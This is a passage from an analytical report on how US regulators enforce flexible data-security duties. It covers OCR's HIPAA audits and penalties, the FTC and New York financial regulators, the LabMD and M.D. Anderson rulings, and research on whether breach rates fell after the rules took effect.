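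OCR most likely launched the program in the last weeks of 2024 and opened the individual audits in 2025. The report to Congress has to count audits, while the web page announces a program, so both could be accurate. The remark about money fits this explanation badly, so the date remains somewhat uncertain, but there is less doubt that the round went ahead. TechTarget's *OCR begins reviewing proposed HIPAA Security Rule comments* reported that Noonan said OCR had contacted 50 firms, speaking at a conference session after the comment period on the proposed Security Rule closed in March 2025.

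The new audits cover the parts of the Security Rule most relevant to hacking and ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays). They could show whether firms have the safeguards as well as the documents. OCR promised a public report but had not published its findings by mid-2026, according to The HIPAA Journal's *State Of HIPAA*.

### The odds of an audit

OCR is very unlikely to audit any given firm. *OCR Enforcement Activity*, by the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, cites OCR's estimate that HIPAA applies to 822,600 covered entities and a million business associates. By that estimate, the yearly odds of an audit during the 2016–2017 round were about 1 in 9,900 for a covered entity and 1 in 49,000 for a business associate.

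Congress's order to conduct periodic audits took effect in February 2010. From then to the end of 2025, OCR audited 281 covered entities in its first two rounds and at most 50 in the third. That is about 21 a year, which gives each entity annual odds of roughly 1 in 40,000 if the number of covered entities has stayed about the same. The odds varied by type of firm, because OCR drew from each category separately. In the second round, which lasted two years, it audited 25 of the roughly 6,000 hospitals in the United States, so a hospital's odds were closer to 1 in 500 a year.

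The hypothetical clinic in the previous section would save $48,000 a year by leaving out a safeguard. If an audit were the only way to be caught, and every audit caught the omission, the fine would have to be about $1.9 billion to outweigh the savings. In practice, audits hardly ever led even to a follow-up review. They cannot have given small firms much reason to do a risk analysis, and a firm that skipped it to save effort was fairly safe from punishment, at least until it had a breach.

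The HHS Office for Civil Rights (OCR) opens a compliance review after every reported breach that affects 500 or more people. It told Congress that 663 of the 730 compliance reviews it opened in 2024 followed such a breach. A clinic that loses the records of 500 patients can therefore expect OCR to ask for its risk analysis, but by then the analysis can no longer prevent the loss.

### Bank examinations are frequent and secret

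For banks, by contrast, federal law generally requires regulators to conduct an on-site examination every 12 months, or every 18 months if the bank is smaller and in good condition. Examiners can review the information security program, so a bank that writes a poor risk assessment has to expect someone to read it. The FTC has no comparable program of routine examinations for firms under its Safeguards Rule, so those firms are in a position closer to the clinic's.

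The public sees very little of what bank examiners find, because regulators treat examination reports and ratings as confidential and a bank generally may not publish its own. Bad news about a bank can frighten depositors, and managers may be more open with examiners if the conversation stays private. New York's Department of Financial Services also keeps its examination reports confidential, so its findings about a particular firm usually become public only if they lead to a penalty. Like OCR's breach investigations, these cases are not a random sample.

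Because bank examinations are secret, the most useful figures are unavailable: the share of banks with an adequate risk assessment, whether small banks do worse than large ones, and how often examiners find the same weakness twice. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, and the regulators' own inspectors general can read examination files, but their published reviews mainly assess the examiners' work and do not give results for each bank. Banks and clinics have similar duties to analyse their risks, but banks are far more likely to be inspected. If regulators published anonymous totals, comparing the two would be a reasonable first test of whether regular inspection makes a flexible duty work, though banks also tend to have more money and staff than clinics.

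## What the enforcement record shows

Penalties are the easiest evidence to find on how regulators enforce flexible duties, because regulators usually publish them. OCR investigations nearly always start with a reported breach or a complaint, so OCR's record is good evidence of what it costs a firm to break the rules but much weaker evidence of how many firms break them.

### From complaint to penalty

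The HHS Office for Civil Rights (OCR) received 30,256 complaints about health privacy and security in 2024. The inspector general's higher figure for 2023 probably includes the civil rights complaints that OCR also handles. OCR gave Congress the following figures for the cases it closed in 2024.

| Outcome | Complaints | Compliance reviews |
|---|---|---|
| All closed cases | 28,228 | 797 |
| Closed before an investigation, or outside OCR's jurisdiction | 26,858 | 20 |
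| Investigated, with too little evidence of a violation | 704 | 44 |
| Advice after an investigation | 3 | 63 |
| Firm took corrective action | 663 | 670 |
| Firm paid a settlement or penalty (part of the row above) | 9 | 13 |
| Total paid | $1,180,781 | $8,763,831 |

OCR closed most complaints after an initial review, often because HIPAA did not cover the organisation or did not forbid what it had done. It answered another 9,392 complaints by advising the organisation how to comply. It investigated only about one complaint in twenty. Of the 797 compliance reviews it closed, 785 began with a breach report.

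When OCR finds a violation, it first asks the firm to fix it. It seeks money if it sees signs of wilful neglect or if the nature and scope of the violation are serious enough. It normally does so by offering a settlement, in which the firm pays a fraction of the possible penalty and accepts a corrective action plan that OCR monitors for one to three years. If talks fail, OCR can impose a civil money penalty, and the firm can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge.

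Few cases end in a payment. In 2024, about 1 in 61 closed compliance reviews did, and about 1 in 3,100 complaints. The 22 payments that year totalled $9,944,612. If OCR's estimate of how many organisations HIPAA applies to is right, an organisation's odds of paying that year were about 1 in 83,000.

Annual totals depend heavily on one or two cases. In 2023, the HHS Office for Civil Rights (OCR) collected $7,735,000 from 14 organisations, including $4.75 million from Montefiore Medical Center in New York. Enforcement has since slowed. *OCR announces 11th and 12th Risk Analysis Initiative enforcement actions* (2026), an alert from the law firm McDonald Hopkins, noted a six-month gap in settlements after August 2025. From January to October 2026, OCR announced at least ten payments, totalling about $3.1 million.

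### What the penalised firms lacked

OCR found a missing or inadequate risk analysis in 14 of the 22 cases from 2024. Those 14 organisations paid $9.0 million, or 91% of the year's total. Six of the other eight cases were about patients' access to their records, and one was about a hospital that sent a patient's full medical history to a prospective employer. The last, against a California physician group called Providence Medical Institute, was the only Security Rule case without a risk analysis finding. Attackers had encrypted the group's servers three times in early 2018, and OCR faulted its access controls and its lack of a contract with a business associate.

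The median of the 14 payments was about $294,000. Northeast Surgical Group in Michigan paid the least, $10,000, after a ransomware attack on the records of 15,298 patients. Solara Medical Supplies, which sells diabetes equipment, paid the most, $3 million, after intruders got into eight employees' email accounts and the company later sent 1,531 breach letters to the wrong addresses. Gulf Coast Pain Management Consultants, with 126 employees, paid $1.19 million because a former contractor could still open its records system.

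The penalties are consistent both with risk analysis being very useful and with it making no difference to whether a firm is breached. Of the 15 Security Rule cases from 2024, 14 included a risk analysis failure. But 54 of the 63 firms that OCR picked at random for audit in 2016 and 2017 also failed on risk analysis, so about 13 of the 15 cases would have had this finding even if breached firms were no worse than the audited ones. OCR also chose which breached firms to penalise, and a missing document is one of the easier violations to prove.

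The case summaries don't resolve the question either. At Children's Hospital Colorado, an intruder got into an email account because multi-factor authentication was off. A thorough risk analysis might have caught that, but so might a rule requiring multi-factor authentication on every account. Most of these firms settled, so no judge tested OCR's findings in those cases, and OCR itself describes the violations as "potential".

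The cases against the 14 organisations took a median of almost six years from the first report or the start of the investigation to the settlement or penalty. Plastic Surgery Associates of South Dakota reported its ransomware attack in July 2017 and settled in May 2024. By then, many of the systems that OCR had faulted were probably no longer in use, and other clinics had waited almost seven years to learn from the case.

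### The Risk Analysis Initiative

In October 2024, OCR began the Risk Analysis Initiative, a series of cases focused on the duty to analyse risks. The law firm Nixon Peabody reported that a settlement in June 2026 was the fourteenth. The table lists thirteen of them.

| Announced | Organisation | People affected | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | Bryan County Ambulance Authority, Oklahoma | 14,273 | $90,000 |
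| Jan 2025 | Elgon Information Systems, records and billing | 31,248 | $80,000 |
| Jan 2025 | Virtual Private Network Solutions, data hosting | Not stated | $90,000 |
| Jan 2025 | Northeast Surgical Group, Michigan | 15,298 | $10,000 |
| Mar 2025 | Health Fitness, wellness plans | 4,304 | $227,816 |
| Apr 2025 | Northeast Radiology | 298,532 | $350,000 |
| Apr 2025 | Guam Memorial Hospital | About 5,000 | $25,000 |
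| Apr 2025 | Comprehensive Neurology | 6,800 | $25,000 |
| May 2025 | Vision Upright MRI | 21,778 | $5,000 |
| Aug 2025 | BST & Co., accountants | 170,000 | $175,000 |
| Feb 2026 | Top of the World Ranch, addiction treatment | 1,980 | $103,000 |
| Mar 2026 | MMG Fusion, software | About 15 million | $10,000 |
| Jun 2026 | Spencer Gifts employee health plan | 10,023 | $450,000 |

The remaining case is one of four ransomware settlements that HHS announced together in April 2026, for $1,165,000 in total. All four organisations lacked an adequate risk analysis, but HHS raised the initiative's count by only one, so the count is lower than the number of times OCR has penalised this failure. Two larger health systems have settled since June. OSF HealthCare, in Illinois, paid $552,250 in July over a ransomware attack in which, according to HHS, the attacker took the data of 53,907 people. Lehigh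 Valley Health Network, in Pennsylvania, paid $800,000 in October. Including these two, nine of the ten payments in 2026 involved a risk analysis failure.

Most of the organisations in the table are small or medium-sized, and the median payment was $90,000. The amounts bear little relation to the harm. Top of the World Ranch paid about $52 for each patient affected. MMG Fusion paid less than a tenth of a cent per person for a breach that, according to Saul Ewing's *HIPAA Business Associate Settles with HHS OCR*, put the names, birth dates and appointment times of about 15 million people on the dark web. OCR may take a firm's finances into account, which probably explains some of the difference.

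Afterwards, OCR mostly requires these firms to do what the Security Rule already required. Under its settlement with HHS (2026), Top of the World Ranch must complete a risk analysis, write a plan to manage the risks it finds, revise its policies and train its staff every year. OCR's summaries for Congress of the 2024 corrective plans show the same pattern, and none mentions a technical safeguard such as encryption. OCR does monitor these firms, usually for two years, so somebody reads their second risk analysis. That is more scrutiny than most firms get, and it might be more useful than the fine.

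### Access to records: a duty with a deadline

OCR had already tried a similar campaign on a more specific duty. Providers must give patients a copy of their records within 30 days of a request, and may extend that once by another 30. Quarles' *Summer May Be Winding Down* (2026), a law firm newsletter, dates OCR's Right of Access Initiative to 2019. By August 2026 the initiative had produced 55 enforcement actions, or about eight a year, which is close to the yearly rate of the Risk Analysis Initiative so far. The access cases have slowed sharply, however. HHS (2025) announced the 54th in December 2025, and the 55th came eight months later.

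Cases about patients' access to their records are easier to prove than risk analysis cases. In the 55th access case, HHS needed little more than the dates when a patient asked Azul Vision, a California eye-care provider, for her records (January 2023) and when she got them (January 2025). Azul paid $50,000. In a risk analysis case, OCR has to show that an analysis was not "accurate and thorough", which is simple if the organization did no analysis and much harder if it did a mediocre one.

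Access cases and risk-analysis cases end differently. In 2024, OCR imposed formal penalties in five of its six access cases, but settled 11 of the 14 that involved risk analysis. In the other three, the firms received formal penalties and waived their right to a hearing. In one access case, Gums Dental Care, a solo practice in Maryland, contested its $70,000 penalty before a judge and then an appeals board, and lost both times. It had ignored OCR's advice in 2019 and did not try to provide the records until 2022. The sample is small, but it fits the idea that regulators can defend a deadline more easily than a standard.

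The access cases are smaller, with a median payment of $100,000 in 2024. Each usually concerns a single patient, whereas a breach exposes thousands. They start from complaints, so OCR can find a violation at a firm that has never had a breach.

It is not known whether the campaign improved compliance. Only 11% of audited firms did well on access in 2016 and 2017, and OCR has published no comparable figure since. The number of resolved complaints that alleged an access problem fell from 796 in 2023 to 541 in 2024, but OCR resolved 27% fewer complaints overall, so much of that fall may be unrelated to compliance. The health lawyer Fisher (2026) wrote in *Record Access Remains an Issue* that the process still does not work as it should and that it is unclear whether the process is improving. Pennic (2026) reported in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* that HHS has since cut the deadline to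 15 days, in a rule issued in November 2026.

OCR is also applying the 60-day limit for breach letters in its security cases. It found that three of the firms that settled over ransomware in 2026, Assured Imaging, OSF and Lehigh Valley, had also sent notice late.

### Financial firms: orders, fines and false certificates

The FTC brought at least 17 cases that alleged violations of the Safeguards Rule between 2004 and 2020:

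- mortgage and title firms: Sunbelt Lending, Nationwide Mortgage, Superior Mortgage, Nations Title, Premier Capital Lending and James B. Nutter;
- other lenders: Goal Financial, which made student loans, and PLS, a payday lender;
- credit reporting: the resellers SettlementOne, ACRAnet and Fajilan, and the credit bureau Equifax;
- tax and payments: TaxSlayer, and PayPal for its Venmo service;
- others: Franklin's Budget Car Sales, the dealership software firm DealerBuilt, and the mortgage data firm Ascension.

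That is about one case a year, for a rule that covers many thousands of firms. The allegations resemble OCR's. The FTC alleged that TaxSlayer, an online tax preparation service, had not assessed its risks and had no written security program until late 2015. By then, attackers had used passwords stolen elsewhere to get into almost 9,000 accounts.

The FTC generally cannot fine a firm for breaking the Safeguards Rule. It can obtain an order, typically for 20 years, that requires a security program and regular outside assessments. If the firm breaks the order, the FTC can seek civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. PLS paid a $101,500 penalty, but for violating a separate rule on the disposal of credit reports. The FTC reached its settlement with Equifax, worth at least $575 million, jointly with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the states, which have powers that the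 FTC lacks. In 2021 the Supreme Court's decision in AMG Capital Management v. FTC ended the main way the FTC had won money for consumers in court. The Government Accountability Office had suggested in 2019 that Congress let the FTC fine firms under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act.

A lender that ignores the Safeguards Rule risks little more than an order to comply. The order also requires 20 years of assessments, which cost money, but the FTC does not conduct routine examinations and may never discover the violation.

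New York's Department of Financial Services has stronger tools. Between March 2021 and August 2025, it imposed at least 14 penalties based wholly or partly on Part 500.

| Year | Firm | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Residential Mortgage Services | $1.5 million |
| 2021 | National Securities | $3 million |
| 2021 | First Unum and Paul Revere, insurers | $1.8 million |
| 2022 | Carnival, the cruise line, which held insurance licences | $5 million |
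| 2022 | Robinhood Crypto | $30 million, largely over money laundering controls |
| 2022 | EyeMed Vision Care | $4.5 million |
| 2023 | bitFlyer USA | $1.2 million |
| 2023 | OneMain Financial | $4.25 million |
| 2023 | First American Title | $1 million |
| 2024 | Genesis Global Trading | $8 million, partly over money laundering controls |
| 2024 | GEICO | $9.75 million, with the state attorney general |
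| 2024 | Travelers | $1.55 million, with the state attorney general |
| 2025 | PayPal | $2 million |
| 2025 | Healthplex, a dental insurance administrator | $2 million |

Excluding the two cases that were partly about money laundering, the median penalty is $2 million, roughly nine times the median payment to OCR in 2024. The department supervises about 3,000 institutions, so each one's chance of a penalty has been around 1 in 1,000 a year. Most of the penalized firms are large, so the comparison with OCR is imperfect.

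In each of the first six cases the department also charged the firm with filing a false annual certificate of compliance. The department can therefore charge a second violation for every year in which the firm claimed to comply and did not. The certificate also makes ignorance a poor excuse, since somebody at the firm had to put the claim in writing. The department still has to prove that the security program fell short, which is easier where Part 500 sets specific requirements. Several of the cases, including National Securities, Carnival and EyeMed, involved missing multi-factor authentication. At EyeMed, nine employees shared the password to one mailbox.

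The department also finds problems without waiting for a breach report. In the Residential Mortgage case, its examiners discovered in 2020 that the firm had suffered a breach the year before and had not reported it. An employee had approved several log-in prompts on her phone that she had not triggered. The firm also lacked a comprehensive risk assessment. OCR hardly ever audits, so it would probably never have learned of such a case.

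Federal bank regulators seldom publish a data security penalty, but the two best known are far larger than anything OCR has collected. In 2020 the OCC fined Capital One $80 million and Morgan Stanley $60 million, together about 14 times everything OCR collected in 2024. Morgan Stanley had not checked the work of a vendor it hired to dispose of equipment from two closed data centres, and devices that still held customers' data ended up on the resale market. In both cases the OCC faulted the bank's risk assessment. Bank examiners can also order improvements in private, so public penalties are only part of their enforcement.

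### Two courts on vague duties

A flexible duty can be hard to enforce against a firm that fights back, and two federal appeals courts have shown why.

LabMD was a small cancer-testing laboratory in Atlanta. An employee in its billing department had installed file-sharing software, which exposed a file with the details of about 9,300 patients. The FTC charged the company in 2013 under its general power to stop unfair business practices, not under the Safeguards Rule, and in 2016 ordered it to set up a security program "reasonably designed" to protect consumers' information. In LabMD v. FTC (2018), the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit assumed that the company's conduct had been unfair but still threw out the order.

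The court considered what would happen if the FTC told a judge that LabMD had broken the order by leaving out some safeguard. If the FTC's expert said a reasonable program needed the safeguard and LabMD's expert disagreed, the judge could not use the order to decide which expert was right. A judge who sided with the FTC would in effect be adding a new term to the order, and would have to do so again at each dispute. The court held that an order cannot require a company to meet "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness".

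The decision concerned an order that a court would enforce with sanctions, so it does not stop an agency from writing a flexible rule. It still seriously limits the FTC, because breaking an order is what exposes a firm to fines. The agency responded by writing more specific orders. Its 2019 order against DealerBuilt, for example, required measures such as encryption, access controls and yearly staff training. As a result, a firm that has already failed once must take the listed measures, while its competitors can still choose their own.

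M.D. Anderson Cancer Center in Texas had a better-documented security program than most firms that OCR pursues. Thieves took an unencrypted laptop from a doctor's home in 2012, and over the next year two people lost unencrypted USB drives. The devices held data on about 35,000 patients. OCR imposed a penalty of $4,348,000, pointing out that the center had adopted an encryption policy in 2006 and then been slow to carry it out. The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit overturned the penalty in 2021, in M.D. Anderson v. HHS, for four reasons:

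1. The Security Rule calls for "a mechanism" to encrypt data. The center had one, with a policy, encryption tools and staff training, and the rule does not demand that it work on every device.
2. The ban on disclosing patients' information covers an act of releasing it to someone, and a theft or loss is not such an act.
3. OCR had imposed no penalty on other organisations that lost unencrypted devices, and did not adequately explain the difference.
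4. OCR had applied a higher yearly cap on penalties than the law allowed.

HHS had by then conceded that it could not defend the full amount and had asked the court to cut it to $450,000.

The decision binds courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. Elsewhere OCR still treats stolen data as an unlawful disclosure, as it did with OSF and Assured Imaging, and because those firms settled, no court considered the point. But the first of the four reasons matters for any rule of this type, because a hospital that has a policy, some tools and a training course can argue that it has met the standard even if a doctor's laptop is unprotected. This is close to the last step in Edelman's account of symbolic compliance, where a judge accepts the existence of a structure as compliance. A defender of the court would answer that HHS wrote the rule and could have required encryption on every device,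 so the hospital should not be penalized for the agency's drafting.

OCR's case is strongest when the document is missing altogether. That may be one reason it concentrates on risk analysis, though it was citing the same failure long before 2021.

### Credit for recognised practices

Since January 2021, Public Law 116-321 has required HHS to consider whether an organisation had "recognized security practices" in place for at least the previous 12 months. If it did, HHS may reduce a fine, end an audit early and favourably, or soften the terms of a settlement. The organisation can choose the cybersecurity framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a set of health industry practices that Congress commissioned in 2015, or another program that a federal statute or regulation recognises. HHS may not raise a fine because an organisation has none of these practices in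 place.

The law makes a flexible duty somewhat more concrete without making anything compulsory. A clinic unsure what "reasonable and appropriate" means can follow a published list of practices and expect some credit for it. The law also risks rewarding organisations that adopt a policy but don't follow it. OCR tried to guard against this in its 2022 guidance by asking for evidence that the practices are in use throughout the organisation.

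There is little sign so far that the credit matters. None of OCR's 22 case summaries for 2024 mentions a reduction on this ground. Firms with good practices may never reach the penalty stage, which would mean the law is working well, or few firms may have claimed the credit. OCR does not publish how often it grants the credit.

### Whether the penalties are large enough

The two-doctor clinic in the earlier example would buy its safeguard only if it expected a fine of $960,000 at every breach.

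OCR's record falls far short of that. In 2024 it closed 797 compliance reviews and collected $8.76 million from them, or about $11,000 per review. If the clinic expects to pay that average for a breach about every 20 years, its penalties come to about $550 a year. Only one review in 61 led to a payment, so a fine would have to be about $59 million to match the $48,000 a year that the clinic saves without the safeguard. The legal caps are far lower. The HIPAA Journal's *HIPAA Violation Fines* lists 2026 caps for violations of one provision in one year that range from $36,505.50 for a firm that did not know of the violation to $2,190,294 for wilful neglect that it failed to correct within 30 days. OCR wants Congress to raise the penalties to make them a better deterrent.

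If a risk analysis costs the clinic $5,000, as in the earlier example, that is nine times the expected penalty, so avoiding the penalty doesn't justify even the cost of the paperwork. The credit under the 2021 law can only reduce that penalty, so it is worth at most $550 a year to the clinic, plus some protection from audits that hardly ever happen.

These sums leave out some costs. OCR required corrective action in 84% of the reviews it closed, and a firm under investigation has to pay lawyers and consultants. But those costs would have to average about $950,000 per breach to close the gap, which is hard to believe for a practice with four laptops. Doctors may also overestimate the odds of a fine after reading about one, and OCR's press releases presumably add to this effect.

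For large organisations, the penalty adds little to what a breach already costs them. Saul Ewing's *Three Healthcare Cybersecurity Items* cites IBM's 2026 estimate that a breach in health care costs $6.64 million on average. OCR's average penalty of $11,000 per review adds less than 0.2% to that. IBM's sample is global and probably leans towards large organisations, but the gap is so wide that a better sample would hardly change the conclusion.

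Patients' lawsuits can cost a firm far more than OCR penalties. The attackers who hit Lehigh Valley in 2023 posted clinical photographs of patients online when the network did not pay the ransom. Fisher (2026), in *Ransomware Fallout*, compared the network's $800,000 payment to OCR with the $65 million it had already agreed to pay to settle a class action. He called the OCR amount a relatively light penalty and wondered whether the agency thought that patients had already got enough. If firms expect lawsuits on that scale, they have to count patients' losses as their own, which the clinic did not do in its calculation. But lawyers profit from such a suit only when the defendant has money and there are many victims or the harm is shocking. A clinic with 3,000 patients and ordinary records is a poor target, so the firms with the least to fear from OCR probably also have the least to fear from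 lawsuits.

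## Whether breaches fell after the rules took effect

The number of large health breaches has more than tripled since firms began reporting them to OCR. *Ransomware Attacks and Data Breaches in US Health Care Systems* (Jiang, Ross and Bai, 2025) analysed every reported breach that affected 500 or more people. Hacking accounts for the whole increase, because breaches from all other causes fell by about a third between 2010 and 2023.

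| Year | Large breaches | Hacking | All other causes | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 216 | 8 | 208 | 6 million |
| 2014 | 314 | 39 | 275 | 19 million |
| 2018 | 369 | 165 | 204 | 15 million |
| 2021 | 715 | 547 | 168 | 60 million |
| 2023 | 745 | 602 | 143 | 167 million |

The yearly number of large healthcare breaches has changed little since 2021. The HIPAA Journal's *Largest Healthcare Data Breaches of 2025* counted 772 for 2025 as of June 2026, a record but only 4% above 2024. The number of people affected varies far more because a single attack can account for most of a year's total. It was 289.8 million in 2024, two-thirds of them from a ransomware attack on the claims processor Change Healthcare, and 139.7 million in 2025. Hacking accounted for 81% of the large breaches that occurred in 2024 and 99% of the people affected, according to the HHS Office for Civil Rights'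 *Annual Report to Congress on Breaches of Unsecured Protected Health Information*.

Theft, by contrast, declined. *Business Associates' Involvement in US Health Care Data Breaches* (Ignatovski, 2026), whose yearly counts are slightly lower, reports that theft fell from 135 of 199 large breaches in 2010 to 10 of 535 in 2024. Organisations don't have to report the theft of a properly encrypted laptop, so the fall probably reflects the spread of encryption, along with the move of records from laptops and paper to servers. The Security Rule had required organisations to consider encryption since 2005, yet large thefts of readable records still occurred more than twice a week in 2010. Most of the fall came after federal law began to require breach notices in 2009 and exempted encrypted data. The timing suggests that the notice duty did more than the flexible duty to consider encryption, although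 laptops with built-in encryption were also becoming common.

### Why breach counts mislead

These totals cannot show whether the Security Rule worked. Most organisations had to comply by 2005, but OCR's list of breaches begins in October 2009, so there is no earlier count for comparison.

Much of the rise also has causes other than poor safeguards. Jiang and his colleagues found no ransomware attacks among the breaches reported in 2010 and 222 among those reported in 2021. Over the same years, federal subsidies helped move patient records from paper to computers, and hospitals handed more of those records to contractors, so one intrusion can now expose the records of far more people. Ignatovski found that contractors were involved in 22% of large breaches up to 2013 and 37% from 2020 to 2025.

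Nobody counts failed attacks, so a rising number of breaches doesn't rule out improving defences. Suppose attackers try 1,000 health organisations in one year and get into 10% of them. Ten years later they try 10,000 and get into 5%. Breaches rise from 100 to 500, even though each attack is half as likely to succeed.

The totals also depend on when and how firms report. Firms often learn the size of a breach long after they first report it. Conduent, a back-office contractor, told OCR in October 2025 that its breach affected 42,616 people, and in mid-2026 it raised the figure to 62.2 million. The government shutdown in late 2025 also stopped OCR from posting any breaches for 43 days. Healthcare Innovation's *2025 Healthcare Data Breach Report Highlights Decline and Emerging Trends* covered an early count that showed a 4.3% fall in breaches for 2025, but later additions turned the fall into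 a 4% rise. Ignatovski's data, which end on 30 December 2025, contain only 178 breaches for that year, and he marks the figure as provisional.

One attack can also produce many reports. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2025 Data Breach Report* (2026) collected 8,019 notices that firms had filed with state and federal agencies in 2025, and traced them to 4,080 separate breaches. Such differences may be why researchers disagree even about the direction of the trend. *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (2023) attributes this disagreement at least partly to inconsistent data collection and reporting, and tries to avoid the problem by using only notices that eight state attorneys general publish under mandatory reporting laws.

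Few studies have found a good enough comparison group to get round these problems.

### Health and finance compared with other sectors

Thaw made the best-known attempt to find out. He used DataLossDB, a database that volunteers built mainly from news reports and public records requests, and found 2,107 relevant US breaches from 2000 to 2010. Of these, 810 were at health and financial organisations, which were already subject to federal security rules when states began to pass breach notification laws. The other 1,297 were at organisations that were mostly not subject to such rules.

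In both groups, reports were rare until about mid-2004, climbed as states passed notification laws, and began to fall around mid-2008. Thaw assumes that by then every firm knew it had to report, so any later fall must come from better security. He fitted a straight line to each group's monthly count from mid-2008 to the end of 2010. The count fell by 0.59 breaches each month at the other organisations, almost four times as fast as in health and finance, where it fell by 0.15.

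The sectors under the federal rules improved more slowly than the others, which Thaw interprets as evidence in favor of the rules. If both groups had the same incentives and resources, and no firm can prevent every breach, then the group already closer to the limit of what firms can prevent would improve more slowly. He concludes that flexible federal rules combined with state notification laws may be as much as four times as effective as notification laws alone, at least in the short term.

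That conclusion depends on health and financial firms having been safer in 2008, and the slopes cannot show whether they were. If breaches in health and finance had fallen faster than elsewhere, a defender of the rules would have called that a success too. Thaw has no count of the firms in each group, so he cannot calculate how often a typical firm in either group had a breach.

His fitted lines also weaken the four-to-one figure. If his months run from January 2000, as the size of his totals implies, the line for other organisations falls from about 27 breaches a month in mid-2008 to 10 at the end of 2010, while the line for health and finance falls from about 14 to 10. Those are falls of 63% and 30%, so the ratio is closer to two to one. By the end, the two regulated sectors were reporting about as many breaches a month as all the other organisations in the data combined. That doesn't prove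 they were less safe, since they hold more of the data that triggers a notice, but it doesn't suggest they were safer either.

The health and finance slope is also not statistically significant (p = 0.12). The data are compatible with anything from a fall of 0.34 breaches a month to a slight rise. Thaw attributes this to a few unusual months and mentions later tests with stronger results. The difference between the two slopes is better supported, since it kept the same direction when he moved the starting dates. But his claim that notification laws improved security in health and finance depends entirely on the uncertain health and finance slope.

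A change in the law may explain part of the gap. The federal duty to report health breaches began in September 2009, halfway through the period Thaw measured, and OCR started to publish large breaches. Health organisations had a new reason to report just when he assumes reporting had levelled off. The extra reports would flatten their trend line even if their security was improving as fast as everyone else's.

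Thaw's numbers are best read as showing that the two groups followed different trends, for reasons his data can't identify. They only weakly support his view that a blend of flexible and fixed rules works best, though he may still be right.

### Three interventions with no visible effect, and one with some

A different approach is to look at the same firms before and after a rule. Grindal (2021), in *What Work?*, a doctoral dissertation, did this for four interventions, using breach reports that state laws make compulsory:

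- the Massachusetts Data Security Law;
- the HITECH Act of 2009, which strengthened HIPAA enforcement and created the federal breach notice duty;
- the FTC's case against Wyndham Hotels over its data security;
- New York's Part 500.

He used segmented regression, which fits a trend to the reports before an intervention and measures how far later reports depart from it. He accounted for each rule's phased introduction and for changes in reporting requirements. He found no effect for the first three rules. In the year after Part 500, there were about 27 fewer breaches than expected from the earlier trend.

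The Wyndham result is the least surprising, since one case against a hotel chain would have to influence many other firms before it affected state totals. The HITECH result matters more here because that law was Congress's main attempt to strengthen enforcement of the HIPAA duties.

The Part 500 result could be a false positive. With four tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is about 19% if none of the interventions did anything. A trend line also cannot separate the rule's effect from the effects of other changes at the same time. Fortune's *Here's When New York State's Cybersecurity Rules Take Effect* (2017), a Reuters story, described the regulation as part of an effort to combat a surge in attacks. Regulators tend to act after bad years, and bad years are often followed by better ones anyway. Grindal warns that the effect does not generalise across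 different settings.

Even so, it is the most encouraging result for rules of this kind. Grindal suggests that New York's rules differed from others in scope, content and penalties.

The Massachusetts regulation is evidence against the popular explanation that breaches fell under Part 500 because it names safeguards, such as multi-factor authentication and encryption, where HIPAA leaves more to the firm. Massachusetts also names safeguards, including encryption of personal data on laptops where technically feasible, while scaling the overall security program to the firm's size and resources. If naming safeguards were enough, breaches should have fallen there too.

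Penalties that firms paid cannot be the reason, since the first known penalty under Part 500 came in March 2021, four years after the rule took effect. HITECH also raised the maximum HIPAA penalties steeply, but Grindal detected no effect. Firms in New York may still have feared future penalties, because the department also controls their licences.

The remaining differences are scope and supervision, which are related. Massachusetts covers any business, anywhere, that holds a resident's personal data, so the state has no list of the firms it regulates and cannot routinely inspect them. New York's rule covers institutions that the department already licensed and examined, and each had to certify its compliance every year from February 2018. The difference in outcomes is probably best explained by whether firms expected someone to check their compliance. This fits the audit record, in which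 OCR rarely checked and risk analyses were missing. But Grindal's comparison covers only four cases, which differ in several ways, so it can only suggest this explanation.

### Newer work on financial firms

In another dissertation, *A Quantitative Study Assessing the Impact of Financial Sector Safeguards Rules*, Dinerman (2024) compared publicly traded financial companies with companies outside the sector from 2005 to 2020. He reports statistically significant differences in the likelihood and severity of breaches and concludes, with some caveats, that regulation can work in this field.

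Dinerman's method, difference-in-differences, compares how two groups change when a rule reaches only one of them. It works best with data from before the rule. But the bank guidelines and the original Safeguards Rule were both in force by 2003, so all his data come from years when the financial firms were already covered. Banks also differ from retailers and manufacturers in many ways besides regulation. For example, banks lose money directly when a thief gets into an account, and federal examiners visit them regularly. These features may explain the differences Dinerman found as much as the Safeguards rules do.

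Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of the two recent amendments. The main provisions of the FTC's amended Safeguards Rule took effect in June 2023, and the last duties in New York's second amendment followed in November 2025. Since firms can take more than a year to report a breach in full, a reliable study of the New York changes is unlikely before 2028.

### Laws that only require notice

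Breach notification laws are a useful contrast because they try to make breaches more expensive for firms rather than regulate their safeguards. Customers who receive a notice may sue or take their business elsewhere. All 50 states and the District of Columbia passed such laws at different times between 2003 and 2018, so researchers can compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one.

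Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, studied the effect of state notification laws on data breaches from 2005 to 2019, using breaches collected by the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse. They found no fall in the number of breaches or records exposed. This held for laws that let victims sue and for breaches by outside hackers. Identity theft did less damage in the years up to 2010, but they found no lasting effect on identity theft or fraud over the whole period.

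The study's estimates are precise, but they do not cleanly compare firms with and without a duty to notify. A notification law protects a state's residents wherever the firm is based. California's law, the first, already applied to any national company with Californian customers, so when another state passed its own law, many of the firms there had been sending notices for years. The study is therefore better evidence that adding one more state law made no difference than that notification never worked. A new law may also lead firms to disclose breaches they would once have kept quiet, which could hide a real fall in breaches.

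Greenwood attributed the lack of effect partly to a "general numbness" (George Mason University, *George Mason research reveals massive failures in U.S. cybersecurity laws*, 2024). If customers ignore breach letters, the firm loses nothing by sending them.

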